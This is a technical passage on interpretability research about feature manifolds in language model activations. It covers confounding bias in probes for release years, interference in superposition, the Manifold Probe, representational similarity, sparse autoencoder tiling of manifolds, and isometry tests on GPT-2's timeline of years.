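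The effect depends on when the drift happens. If the share of films rises steadily, the averages still form an evenly spaced straight line, but it is tilted and about 12% too long. If the whole rise falls in the 1970s, that decade spans 3.1 units and every other decade spans 0.86. The analyst would then see a break in the model's timeline that exists only in the catalogue of works. The bias occurs even though the film direction doesn't overlap with the date line in this example. In the full activation space, dependence between the features is enough to cause it.

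### Release years in practice

The standard data on release years come from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023). Gurnee and Tegmark ran the titles of 31,321 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 through the Llama 2 models and trained linear probes to predict the date from the activation at the last token. They note that the three kinds of work are not spread evenly over time.

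In one check that bears directly on the bias, they left one kind of work out of the probe's training data and then tested the probe on it. Their error measure is the share of works whose predicted dates are closer to a given work's true date than that work's own predicted date is, so chance is 0.5. Leaving out the kind of work being tested raised the error from 0.224 to 0.305 for Llama 2 7B. The increase was no smaller for the 70-billion-parameter model, whose error rose from 0.159 to 0.271. In the same test on the death years of historical figures, the error barely changed (0.164 to 0.168 for the 7B model).

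The left-out works still came out in roughly the right order. A probe with weights w would behave this way if the model added a fixed vector for "film", because that vector would shift every film's prediction by the same amount. Gurnee and Tegmark also found that the first several principal components separated the kinds of entity in a dataset. The vectors for different kinds are therefore large, so a modest change in the mix of kinds could move the averages a long way. These results don't measure b(z) directly.

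Fame is a less visible confounder. The dataset keeps only works whose Wikipedia pages had at least 5,000 views between 2018 and 2020, and a song from 1955 that passes this filter is probably better established than a typical one from 2015. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which tested models on facts about universities, bridges and similar entities, found a correlation of 0.50 between recognition and the logarithm of the number of Wikipedia language editions covering the entity. Fame helped much less with founding years than with names, plausibly because most mentions of a famous bridge don't include the year it opened.

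If songs and films behave similarly, fame both contributes its own features to η and affects whether the activation contains the date at all. Suppose the model represents the date for only a fraction q(z) of the works from year z, and adds nothing for the others. If φ is centred on zero, the averages for each year trace q(z)φ(z), which pulls the curve towards its centre in years where many works have no date represented. Subtracting a vector can't correct this, because q(z) multiplies φ(z).

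Analysts can remove the part of the bias that comes from properties they have recorded. They can average within each kind of work and then weight the kinds equally in every year, or they can subtract each group's mean activation. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subtracted group means from language model activations in *Adversarial Concept Search* because the angles between raw activations mostly reflected which background cluster, such as a type of prompt, the inputs came from.

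Subtracting group means can overcorrect when the groups differ in z. If most books in the data are old, the mean activation for books contains the typical position of an old work as well as the vector for "book". The averages after subtraction are

φ(z) − Σ P(g | z) E[φ | g], summed over the groups g

so part of the date signal disappears with the group. A regression that fits date and kind together avoids this, provided that enough years contain more than one kind. Subtracting a matched context, as researchers have done around the weekday circle, is aimed at the same problem. All these corrections leave the influence of properties that nobody labelled.

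### The size of random overlap

After an analyst projects activations onto the manifold's subspace, other features cause error only to the extent that their directions overlap with that subspace. Random directions give a baseline for the overlap between unrelated features. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector in m dimensions add up to 1, so each averages 1/m. The vector's coordinate along any fixed direction is the cosine of the angle between the two, so the root-mean-square cosine is 1/√m. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2 7B, that is 1/64, or about 0.016.

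An activation contains many features at once. If 50 other features are active with equal strength and their overlaps have random signs, the contributions add like the steps of a random walk:

√50 × 1/64 ≈ 0.11

The interference along any given direction is thus about 0.11 of one feature's length. If all 50 overlaps had the same sign, it would be 0.78. For a manifold that occupies six dimensions, the interference is √6 times as large as for a single direction, or about 0.27. Before projection, the 50 features have a combined length of about 7, so projecting onto the right subspace removes most of the interference before any averaging.

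Arranging the vectors differently can't make the typical overlap much smaller. Shi and colleagues explain that the squared overlaps between n unit vectors in m dimensions, summed over all ordered pairs, must be at least n(n − m)/m. When n is much larger than m, this minimum averages nearly 1/m per pair, which random directions already achieve. Training can only affect which pairs overlap more and which overlap less. For example, Guha's figure of 0.0645 for the token embeddings of Llama 2 7B is about twice what random directions would give.

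Random overlap mostly adds scatter. When the 50 features vary independently of z, their average contribution is the same at every z, and more prompts are needed only to average out the noise around it. A projected curve is biased only when a feature both overlaps with the subspace and depends on z. But projection may not exclude other z-dependent features if the analyst finds the subspace from the averages themselves, because a large b(z) will appear among the averages' top principal components.

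Overlap between features may also cause errors in the network's own computation. Lu and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 3B two-step questions, such as what year the writer of *1984* was born, and kept those for which the model could answer both steps separately. They estimated interference from the angle between the activations for the two steps. When they sorted the questions into bins by interference, the correlation between interference and accuracy was −0.855. The result is correlational and uses whole activations (after subtracting cluster means) rather than isolated features, but it is evidence against the idea that a model filters out all of its own interference.

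### The Manifold Probe

Modell's Manifold Probe recovers a manifold from labelled activations without computing a separate average for each value. It relies on the fact that a curve occupying d dimensions can be written as

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + … + u_d f_d(z)

where each u is a fixed direction in activation space and each f is an ordinary function of the concept, such as a ramp or a wave. For a flat circle of months, two functions are enough, a cosine and a sine. The probe learns the functions first and the directions second.

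To find the first function, it searches over functions f, weight vectors w and offsets c together, looking for the smallest value of

Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − c)² + λ_w‖w‖² + λ_f ∫ f″(z)² dz

The first term, summed over the training examples, measures how badly a linear readout of the activation predicts f(z). An ordinary linear probe minimises the same term with f fixed in advance, for instance at f(z) = z. The second term discourages large weights, which tend to fit chance patterns in the training set. The third is a smoothness penalty, which is zero when f is a straight line and grows with its curvature, to keep f from bending to fit individual works. The function must also have mean zero and variance one, since otherwise the useless solution f = 0 would be optimal. The search then repeats for a second function uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

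In the second stage, the probe regresses the activations on each learned function. The direction for function k is the slope of that regression,

uₖ = (1/N) Σ fₖ(zᵢ)(xᵢ − x̄)

where N is the number of examples and x̄ is the mean activation. The two stages produce different vectors for a reason. The best weights w for reading a function lean away from other features that would interfere, while u is the direction in which the activation actually moves. Shi and colleagues give the size of the gain in an idealised case, with n evenly spread unit directions in m dimensions and uncorrelated features of equal variance. Reading every feature along its own direction then produces n/m times the squared error of the best linear readout.

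The optimisation has a closed-form solution. Write f as a weighted sum of fixed, overlapping bumps (cubic B-splines), f(z) = β·h(z), so that only the weights β are unknown. Let X hold the centred activations, one row per example, and H the centred values of the bumps. The smoothness penalty becomes βᵀSβ for a known matrix S. For any β, the best readout is the ridge regression w = (XᵀX + λ_w I)⁻¹XᵀHβ. Substituting it back leaves βᵀMβ to minimise, with

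M = Hᵀ(I − A)H + λ_f S and A = X(XᵀX + λ_w I)⁻¹Xᵀ

Under the variance constraint, the solutions satisfy Mβ = νΣβ, where Σ = HᵀH/N. The d eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues ν give the d functions. Modell prefers to alternate between a regression for w and one for β, which converges to the same solution and allows different penalties for each function.

Modell applied the probe to Llama 2 7B activations for 29,503 works from Gurnee and Tegmark's release-date data and 17,381 places in the United States. Half of each dataset was held out for testing. For dates, the most readable function was close to the release year. Gurnee and Tegmark's ordinary probe had predicted the year with a held-out R² of 0.788 at 60% of the model's depth. At every layer, the new probe's first function scored about the same as an ordinary probe for the year. For places, the new probe found a function easier to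 read than either latitude or longitude.

Modell then rotated the top five date functions from layer 16 so that each was concentrated on a short period. The rotated functions roughly separated the decades, with held-out R² values between 0.34 and 0.44. These values sum to 1.97, and rotation hardly changes the sum, so if the first unrotated function accounts for about 0.79, the other four average only about 0.3. The model's rough position on the timeline is therefore much easier to read than the bends of the curve.

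The steering test used 1,400 held-out works, 200 from each decade. For every layer and target year, Modell added 100 times the recovered vector for that year to the activation at the end of the title, then measured how likely the model was to complete the prompt with a year within two years of the target. This shifted the answers towards the target, most strongly at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade. The effect dropped sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20. The model remained about as likely as before to answer with a year, except when the target was in the 1950s. Because the multiplier was so large, the test is good evidence that these directions influence the answer but much weaker evidence about the curve's spacing.

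The method assumes that z is independent of the other features, and the proof uses this to replace E[x | z] with φ(z) plus a constant. Without independence, the probe converges on φ(z) + b(z), the same biased curve as the averages. The smoothness penalty doesn't remove the bias, because the mix of songs, films and books can also change smoothly. In the invented example with a steady rise in films, the share of films is a linear function of the year, so the probe would tilt u₁ towards the film direction. Steering wouldn't reveal the error, since φ(z) would still move the date regardless of b(z). Fitting songs, films and books separately and comparing the shapes of the three curves would be a better test, but Modell doesn't report this.

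### Two networks with the same features

Interference also distorts comparisons between networks. A common method, representational similarity analysis, gives two networks the same inputs, computes the similarity of every pair of activations within each network, and correlates the two lists of similarities. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, worked out what this correlation measures when each network stores more features than it has dimensions.

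If A is the matrix whose columns are a network's feature directions, its Gram matrix G = AᵀA lists the inner products between all pairs of directions. For uncorrelated features of equal variance and many inputs, the score between networks a and b is approximately

Tr(G_a G_b) / √(Tr(G_a²) Tr(G_b²))

This is the cosine similarity of the two Gram matrices. The features themselves no longer appear in it, so the score depends only on how each network arranges them.

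Take n = 1,000 features in m = 100 dimensions, with random unit directions chosen independently in each network. Each Gram matrix has 1,000 ones on its diagonal, which contribute 1,000 to the sum of squares. It also has 999,000 entries off the diagonal with an average square of 1/100, which contribute 9,990. The two networks share the diagonal, but their other entries are unrelated and cancel on average. The expected score is therefore about

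1,000 / (1,000 + 9,990) ≈ 0.09

which is close to m/n = 0.1. Two networks with exactly the same features would look almost unrelated. The features need not be lost, either. If no more than 16 are active at once, the usual rule of thumb for recovering sparse signals asks for about 16 × ln(1,000/16) ≈ 66 dimensions, up to a constant factor. Liu and colleagues confirmed the formula in simulations with 1,000 features and 200 random pairs of encodings per setting. Two other standard scores, linear regression and linear centred kernel alignment, behaved in the same way.

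The distortion can even make networks with partly different features score higher than networks with identical features. Liu and colleagues found this for some pairs when they compared networks that shared between 70% and 100% of their features and varied how tightly the second network compressed them. The reasoning above gives an example with 1,000 features in each network and 450 dimensions in the first. The score is about 0.20 if the second network has identical features in 150 dimensions, and about 0.25 if it has 450 dimensions but shares only 80% of the features.

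Liu and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders can undo this interference. In simulations with 1,024 features, they trained autoencoders with access to the true features. Latents recovered from one network predicted the other network's activations almost perfectly, as long as there were enough dimensions for recovery. Autoencoders trained only on activations did nearly as well, and much better than the raw activations. In the vision models DINO and CLIP, latents scored higher than raw activations for most of the 630 pairs of layers. Some of that improvement may come from joint training, because the researchers trained the autoencoders for each pair together, partly to reconstruct one model's activations from the other's. Autoencoders also break up manifolds, which is a further problem.

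The figure of m/n also assumes that the two networks arrange their features independently, which is unlikely when features are correlated. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained ten small classifiers from different random starts and correlated the cosines between their class directions. The average agreement was 0.17 to 0.18 with uncorrelated inputs and 0.80 to 0.92 when correlations linked all the classes. Months and weekdays are strongly correlated features, so two networks probably arrange them alike even if the rest of their activations look unrelated. Isolating two month manifolds before comparing them is therefore better than scoring whole activations.

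### Incidental and structural interference

A feature manifold is made of overlapping directions, so not all overlap is a source of error. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes two kinds of interference. Incidental interference arises when a model packs unrelated features into the same dimensions to save space, which works well if they rarely occur together, like marine biology and abstract algebra. Structural interference arises when features share dimensions because they are related, like the days of the week.

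If the days of the week lie on an ideal flat circle, the directions for neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62, and those for days three apart have a cosine of −0.90. In magnitude, these are about 40 and 58 times the 1/64 expected from random directions in Llama 2 7B. Making the seven directions perpendicular to remove interference would erase the circle.

Structural overlap can even supply most of a feature's reading. Prieto and colleagues write a linear autoencoder's reading of feature i as ‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ plus interference from the other features. If the features vary together in no more dimensions than the network has, the interference equals (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ, so the reading equals fᵢ. For twelve months whose variation lies entirely in the plane of a circle, ‖wᵢ‖² is 2/12, so a sixth of each month's reading comes from its own direction and the rest from overlap with the other eleven.

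Ivanov and colleagues use the matrix F = WWᵀ, where the columns of W are the feature directions, to find groups of related features without knowing the groups in advance. In their example, the directions for rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in one plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along a separate axis. The plane has eigenvalue 3/2 and the axis has eigenvalue 2, so sorting the features by eigenspace recovers the two games. Real features are harder to sort, because two unrelated triangles in separate planes would both have eigenvalue 3/2 and be grouped together, and because in a language model the analyst has to estimate W first.

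Retraining the model gives another clue, because overlap that reappears from a different random start probably reflects the data. But this doesn't prove that the overlapping features are meaningfully related. Elhage and colleagues found that features in toy models tend to interfere when they are anticorrelated, so two unrelated topics that never occur together could share a dimension in every run.

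The boundary between φ and η also depends on what the analyst counts as part of the concept. Text about December often mentions Christmas, so the average activation for December contains some of the Christmas feature. If that feature is active only because the prompts mention the holiday, it belongs to η and biases the curve. If the model represents December partly through its association with Christmas, it belongs to φ. An average over ordinary text can't separate the two cases, but prompts that mention December without Christmas, such as ones about invoices or rainfall, could.

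## Errors added by sparse autoencoders

Averages and regressions can separate a manifold from other features only if the analyst has labels for the concept. Sparse autoencoders need no labels, so researchers often use them to find features that nobody thought to look for. But sparse autoencoders represent each feature as a single direction, which causes new errors when the feature is curved.

### Rebuilding a circle from single directions

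Suppose a feature lies on a circle of radius 1, and an autoencoder has n latents with directions evenly spaced around the circle. If only one latent is active at a time, the best one for any point is the nearest, which is at most π/n radians away. For a point at angle θ from that latent's direction, the best strength is cos θ, which leaves a residual of length sin θ. The largest residual is therefore sin(π/n), or about 0.38 for n = 8 and 0.13 for n = 24.

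Two fixed perpendicular axes can reconstruct the same circle exactly, because the point at angle t has coordinates (cos t, sin t) along them. Some of these coordinates are negative, and a ReLU can't produce negative strengths, so the autoencoder needs four latents, one for each direction along each axis. Two of the four are active at almost every point.

Training can still favour the inexact solution. The loss ‖x − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₀ adds λ for every active latent. With λ = 0.1, the averages around the circle are:

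| Latents | Active at once | Largest residual | Mean squared residual | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.182 | 0.282 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.087 | 0.187 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.050 | 0.150 |
| 24 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.006 | 0.106 |

Six latents that each cover a sixth of the circle already have a lower loss than the exact solution. Many autoencoders penalise the sum of the latents' strengths instead of the number of active latents, which reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders of this kind on a circle. The loss kept falling until there were dozens of latents, each active on a short arc.

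A reconstruction can explain most of the variance and still distort the manifold's shape. With eight latents active one at a time, the reconstruction explains 95% of the circle's variance, but the reconstructed points lie on eight separate radial line segments, each running from 0.92 to 1 unit from the centre. Two points 44° apart are reconstructed as the same point if a latent's direction lies midway between them. Two almost identical points on either side of a boundary between latents are reconstructed 0.71 units apart. Averaging over more prompts doesn't remove these errors.

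If a concept has only seven values, such as the days of the week, seven latents, one per day, can reconstruct every value exactly. The analyst must then work out that these latents belong together. Missing one leaves a gap in the recovered circle, and including an unrelated latent mixes another feature into it.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, define what a good representation of a manifold would be. Suppose that the manifold occupies d dimensions of activation space, such as two for a circle or three for a helix. An autoencoder captures it at precision ε if there is one fixed group S of at most d latents such that

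‖x − Σ aᵢ(x)vᵢ‖ ≤ ε, summed over the latents i in S

for every point x on the manifold, where vᵢ is the direction of latent i and aᵢ(x) is its strength. The same few latents then describe the whole manifold, and their strengths serve as coordinates.

An autoencoder with more than d latents for a manifold can instead divide the manifold among them, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. In shattering, each latent is active on its own patch, and latents for different patches are rarely active together. Larger manifolds require more latents. In dilution, several latents with heavily overlapping patches are active at each point, but no group of d or fewer latents accounts for the whole manifold. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes a temperature manifold where one latent responds to cold weather at one end and another to extreme heat at the other.

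Bhalla and colleagues also prove a condition for capture. Let μ be the largest cosine, ignoring sign, between any two directions in the dictionary. Suppose that d of the latents span exactly the manifold's subspace, that the autoencoder rebuilds every point on the manifold to within δ, and that

μ < 1/(2d − 1)

An idealised decoder that uses this dictionary then captures the manifold at a precision proportional to δ.

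The condition ensures that a search for the best-matching latent always selects one from the correct group. Let c be the largest absolute value of any coefficient in the correct combination of latents for a point. The latent with that coefficient overlaps with the point by at least c(1 − (d − 1)μ), because each of the other d − 1 latents can reduce the overlap by at most cμ. A latent outside the group can overlap with the point by at most dcμ. The first bound is larger than the second exactly when μ < 1/(2d − 1).

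To meet this strict condition for a circle, every pair of directions in the dictionary must be at least 71° apart. For a six-dimensional curve like the character count in Haiku, they must be at least 85° apart. Michaud and colleagues examined Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. In some of its dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with another latent, so those dictionaries fail the condition even for a circle. They could still capture a manifold, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The idealised decoder also picks latents one at a time and can use negative coefficients, whereas a standard autoencoder computes all its coefficients in one pass and keeps them non-negative.

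### Synthetic shapes and Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues tested trained autoencoders on 48 manifolds they built: six variants each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. They scaled the manifolds to the same average size and placed each in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. They made two million training activations by adding points from four manifolds at a time. Their autoencoders had 512 latents and kept only the k largest strengths for each activation, with k ranging from 3 to 25. The score was the share of a manifold's variance that a selected group of about d latents could rebuild, using the strengths the autoencoder produced.

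The score peaked near k = 4 active latents. With fewer, unrelated manifolds shared the same latents. With many more, redundant latents were active at every point (dilution). Capture can't be complete even at the peak, because four of these manifolds together occupy about ten dimensions on average, and four active latents can't supply ten coordinates.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained autoencoders of five designs (standard, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The designs differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents. The researchers analysed only autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations, and tested them on concepts such as colours, temperatures, ages, weekdays and years.

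None of the designs achieved compact capture. As the group of latents for a manifold grew, the variance explained kept rising well past d latents before levelling off, which indicates dilution. For the manifold of years, most autoencoders had some latents for the decade and other latents for the final digit, which were active once every ten years. For the manifold of weekdays, different latents responded to different days.

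The manifolds were more stable across autoencoders than the latents. When Bhalla and colleagues matched latents between autoencoders, the directions aligned poorly. The activation strengths also aligned poorly on random text, but they aligned well on inputs from a single manifold. Two autoencoders can therefore divide up a curve differently and still preserve much of the same geometry, so unstable latents aren't evidence that the manifold is unstable.

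### Regrouping the latents

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle by grouping latents with similar directions. That works when many latents tile a small region, but two latents that capture a circle can be perpendicular, and latents on opposite sides of a tiled circle point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead group latents by when they are active, using the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. They set sᵢ to 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't, and fit

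p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The field hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly latents i and j depend on each other when all other latents are held fixed. It is positive for latents that tend to be active together and negative for latents that exclude each other. Couplings within a group should be mostly positive under capture, mostly negative under shattering, and mixed under dilution. The researchers therefore use a clustering algorithm to find groups with large couplings of either sign, and check that the activation strengths in each group vary in only a few dimensions.

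In a small test with three latents each for colours, weekdays and temperatures, Ising couplings clearly separated the three groups. So did a simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, but the similarity between the latents' directions did not. Applied to an entire autoencoder, the method recovered the manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, and found an unfamiliar one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text.

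Once an analyst has a group of latents, projecting the original activations onto the span of the group's directions gives the most faithful picture of the manifold. In the circle example, any two latents that don't point in the same or opposite directions span the whole plane, so projection recovers the entire circle, while adding up those two latents' contributions recovers only two spokes. However, projection also brings back interference from other features, because it doesn't take into account which latents the autoencoder activated.

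Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of regrouping "a workaround, not a solution". Latents that respond to several concepts blur the couplings, and there is no clear pattern of couplings to detect under dilution, the regime they found in Llama. Grouping is also harder when concepts often occur together. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested two other grouping methods on 128 synthetic features. The average R² for recovering a feature was lower when features were correlated than when they occurred independently, falling from 0.60 to 0.41 for one method and from 0.65 to 0.59 for the other.

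A more direct remedy is to build the groups into the dictionary. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) introduced the block-sparse featurizer, in which each dictionary entry is a small block of directions and the sparsity limit applies to the number of active blocks. Coordinates within an active block can take any value, including negative ones, so one block can represent a whole circle. On synthetic manifolds, three versions had average R² values between 0.93 and 0.97, compared with about 0.53 for a TopK autoencoder. In the vision model InceptionV1, one block covered every orientation of a curved edge, while ordinary latents each covered a narrow range. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same design to networks that control robots.

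Jerpelea and Ananthram obtained a lower average of 0.77, though correlations between features didn't reduce it. Some manifolds were split between two blocks that held nearly perpendicular parts of the shape. An analyst who looked at only one block would see a flattened version, as in a plot that leaves out some of the manifold's dimensions. Blocks can also be too large. Some three-dimensional blocks captured up to three unrelated one-dimensional features, which an analyst could mistake for a single surface.

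### When common manifolds use up the dictionary

Tiling a common manifold can also leave too few latents for rarer features. Michaud and colleagues model this as a problem of dividing N latents among features. Feature i occurs with probability pᵢ and adds a loss Lᵢ(nᵢ) when it has nᵢ latents. If features occupy perpendicular subspaces and no latent serves two features, training should choose the nᵢ that minimise

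Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), subject to Σ nᵢ = N

For a feature that is just present or absent, one latent removes most of the loss and a second doesn't reduce it further. If all features were like this, an autoencoder with N latents would learn the N most common ones. For a manifold, adding more latents can keep reducing the loss, as it did for the circle.

Michaud and colleagues assume that frequencies fall as pᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α), where i is the feature's rank, and that each feature's loss falls as n^−β. At the best allocation, one more latent reduces the total loss equally wherever it goes. This gives nᵢ ∝ i^−γ, with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β), and the result depends on which exponent is larger:

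- If α < β, the number of features learned grows in proportion to N.
- If β < α, the most common features take a fixed share of all the latents, and the number of features learned grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

For α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the second exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary 100 times larger learns only about 25 times as many features. The most common feature takes up about a third of the latents.

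A single manifold can be enough to cause this. In a simulation with α = 0.5, Michaud and colleagues made only the most common feature a manifold and all the others present-or-absent. When β was much smaller than α, an autoencoder with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features. A rough calculation gives a similar number. If the manifold has n latents and the autoencoder has learned D features, the two marginal gains balance when

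βn^−(1+β) = D^−1.5

With β = 0.05 and n = 97 million, D is about 2.9 million.

Nobody knows whether real autoencoders are in this regime. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope autoencoders by how often they were active and found slopes of −0.74 and −0.57 on logarithmic axes. They suggest that α could therefore be about 0.5 to 0.7. But under their definition of α, the slope is −(1 + α), which would make α negative and put these autoencoders on the harmless side of the threshold. Neither estimate of α is reliable, because tiling also changes how often latents are active.

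The best evidence against the problem comes from the shape of the manifolds. On hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, where every point is the same distance from the centre, β was only about 0.05. For the higher-dimensional spheres, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. When the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about 2d latents, which matches a solution with one latent for each end of each axis. Real features often vary in intensity, and the weekday representations found by Engels and colleagues were closer to a cone than to a ring.

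The Llama results show that varying intensity doesn't guarantee compact capture, but they don't show that thousands of latents gather on one manifold. If latents did gather this way, many should have close neighbours. Michaud and colleagues found few close neighbours in Gemma 2 2B, and in one autoencoder they checked, the nearest neighbours of the most crowded latents were never active. They found a larger share of close neighbours in InceptionV1, but those could be duplicate latents.

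### Dimension, curvature and the remaining error

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, studied the reconstruction error of whole layers. They used 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For a fixed number of active latents, they describe the error of an autoencoder with N latents as

L(N) = A·N^−r + B

where r is the rate of improvement and B is a floor that no number of latents can remove.

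Most layers had only two dictionary sizes in common, which isn't enough to separate r from B. For these layers, Zaher and colleagues set B to zero and compared the resulting rate with the geometry of the activations. They measured intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which a point can move along the manifold, and curvature, which they estimated from how much worse a flat fit becomes over a larger neighbourhood. Both measurements use straight-line distance, not the pullback metric. Together, dimension and curvature predicted the rates in held-out blocks of layers with an R² of 0.83 for the 2B model and 0.96 for the 9B model. The best predictions from layer depth alone had R² values of −0.29 and 0.18, respectively.

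Dimension and curvature are positively correlated in Gemma, so Zaher and colleagues separated their effects using 150 synthetic manifolds in 128 dimensions. Intrinsic dimension ranged from 4 to 16, and 13 of the manifolds were flat. They trained autoencoders with 256 to 4,096 latents, 32 active at once. Among the curved manifolds with at least seven intrinsic dimensions, dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how quickly reconstruction improved as latents were added, and curvature alone explained 9%. Curvature explained 51% of the variation in the error left at 4,096 latents, and dimension explained 23%. The autoencoders rebuilt the flat manifolds almost perfectly.

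A manifold with q intrinsic dimensions is nearly flat close to any point, where q directions describe it well. Further away it bends, which can involve up to q(q + 1)/2 more directions. An autoencoder with fewer than q + q(q + 1)/2 active latents may not be able to represent all of the bending. With 32 active latents, the limit falls between six and seven intrinsic dimensions, so the comparison starts at seven.

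This argument doesn't prove that some error must remain however many latents are added. With one active latent, the circle also falls below the limit, but its largest residual, sin(π/n), goes to zero as the number of latents, n, grows. The same is true of any bounded, noise-free manifold if the encoder always picks the best latent, because enough latents can place a direction as close as desired to every point. But the number of latents needed can become impractically large. With one active latent, halving the largest residual on a manifold with q intrinsic dimensions takes about 2^q times as many latents, which is twice as many for a circle but about 33,000 times as many for 15 dimensions.

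The evidence for a floor in real models is also limited. Only six layers, three in each model, had enough dictionary sizes to estimate B. Within each model, layers with higher dimension and curvature had higher floors, as predicted, but a random order would match the prediction one time in six for one model and one time in 36 for both. The largest dictionaries may also be undertrained, which can look like a floor. Those with about a million latents were trained on 16 billion tokens, but Zaher and colleagues estimate that they needed about 60 billion. In the synthetic experiment, the "floor" is the error at 4,096 latents. Zaher and colleagues therefore claim only that the error shrinks slowly over the sizes they could test, and leave open whether it would persist in an unlimited dictionary.

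A sparse autoencoder's error across a whole layer doesn't bound its error for one manifold. If the weekday circle accounts for 1% of the variance in the activations, an autoencoder that explains 85% of the variance could miss the circle completely. With labelled prompts, an analyst can measure the loss by averaging the residual x − x̂ for each value of the concept, where x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction. If the average residuals for two days have lengths of 0.1 and 0.2, the distance between the reconstructed centroids is wrong by at most 0.3. This bound applies to the full reconstruction, so an analyst who keeps only one group of latents has to recompute the residual for that group, after removing the average contribution of the other latents.

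## Choosing the wrong distance for the concept

Even a perfectly recovered curve can fail a test of isometry, because the test compares lengths along the curve with a distance that the analyst has assigned to the concept. When the concept is calendar years, the obvious distance is |x − y|, the number of years between x and y. If lengths along the curve aren't proportional to |x − y|, the recovered curve may be distorted, or it may be accurate and the model may space the years differently from the calendar. A failed test doesn't show which explanation is right, because the result depends on both the curve and the chosen distance.

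A good fit between the chosen distance and the recovered curve doesn't prove that either is correct. Suppose a model spaces years evenly, but interference stretches the recent end of the recovered curve. An analyst who replaces |x − y| with a distance that also stretches recent years will get an excellent fit and wrongly conclude that the model spaces recent years farther apart.

### From local similarity to path length

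Modell and colleagues derive a scaled isometry from a hypothesis about cosine similarity. It covers only feature values z and z′ that are closer than some small ε:

cos(φ(z), φ(z′)) = g(d(z, z′)²)

where g has a continuous second derivative and g′(0) < 0, so similarity falls as short distances grow. Their theorem is that if φ is also continuous and one-to-one, a path of length L in the concept space becomes a path of length √(−2g′(0))·L on the manifold.

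To prove it, cut the path into n short pieces, so that the ends of each piece are at most L/n apart. Since every φ(z) has length one, expanding g around zero gives

‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² = −2g′(0)d² − g″(c)d⁴

for some c between 0 and d². Write s for √(−2g′(0)). Two non-negative numbers never differ by more than the square root of the difference between their squares, so each step on the manifold differs from s·d by at most Kd², where K² is the largest value of |g″| over short distances. The n errors add up to at most n·K(L/n)² = KL²/n, which vanishes as n grows. Meanwhile the summed steps approach the true lengths of both paths.

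The argument uses only similarities between nearby points, because every step can be shorter than ε. On a circle of radius 1, the cosine at angle d is cos d, so g′(0) = −½ and s = 1. The straight line between opposite points has length 2, while the arc between them has length 3.14. But twelve straight steps of 30° around the circle add up to 6.21, close to the circumference of 6.28.

The measured length of a timeline depends on how smooth g is. Karkada and colleagues found that the co-occurrence of years in Wikipedia falls off roughly as exp(−|x − y|/σ), where σ sets the rate. This function has a sharp corner at zero. If the cosines followed it exactly, the representations of two nearby years would be about √(2|x − y|/σ) apart, so a four-year step would be only twice as long as a one-year step. Sampling the timeline four times as finely would double its measured length. A model with limited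 dimensions drops the highest-frequency waves, which rounds off the corner, but the length still depends on how many waves it keeps. Comparing the lengths of different decades is safer if every step covers the same number of years.

### The twentieth century in GPT-2

Modell and colleagues tested the years 1900 to 1999 in layer 7 of GPT-2 small. They took the activations that Engels and colleagues had rebuilt from a group of autoencoder latents, scaled each to length one, and estimated distances along the curve with a graph that joins neighbouring points. Ranking the points by their distance from 1900 reproduced the calendar order almost perfectly, with a Spearman correlation above 0.99. But distances along the curve had no regular linear relationship with |x − y|, the number of years between two points, with recent years too far apart.

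They then tried

d(x, y) = |log(2019 − x) − log(2019 − y)|

with 2019 as the year OpenAI released GPT-2. This distance had a correlation of 0.99 with distance along the curve. The logarithm leaves the order of the years intact, so order and topology can't help an analyst choose between the two distances.

With |x − y|, the decades from 1900 to 1910 and from 1989 to 1999 are equally long. With the logarithm, their lengths are log(119/109) = 0.088 and log(30/20) = 0.405, so the later decade is about 4.6 times as long, and the years from 1950 to 1999 take up 69% of the whole timeline.

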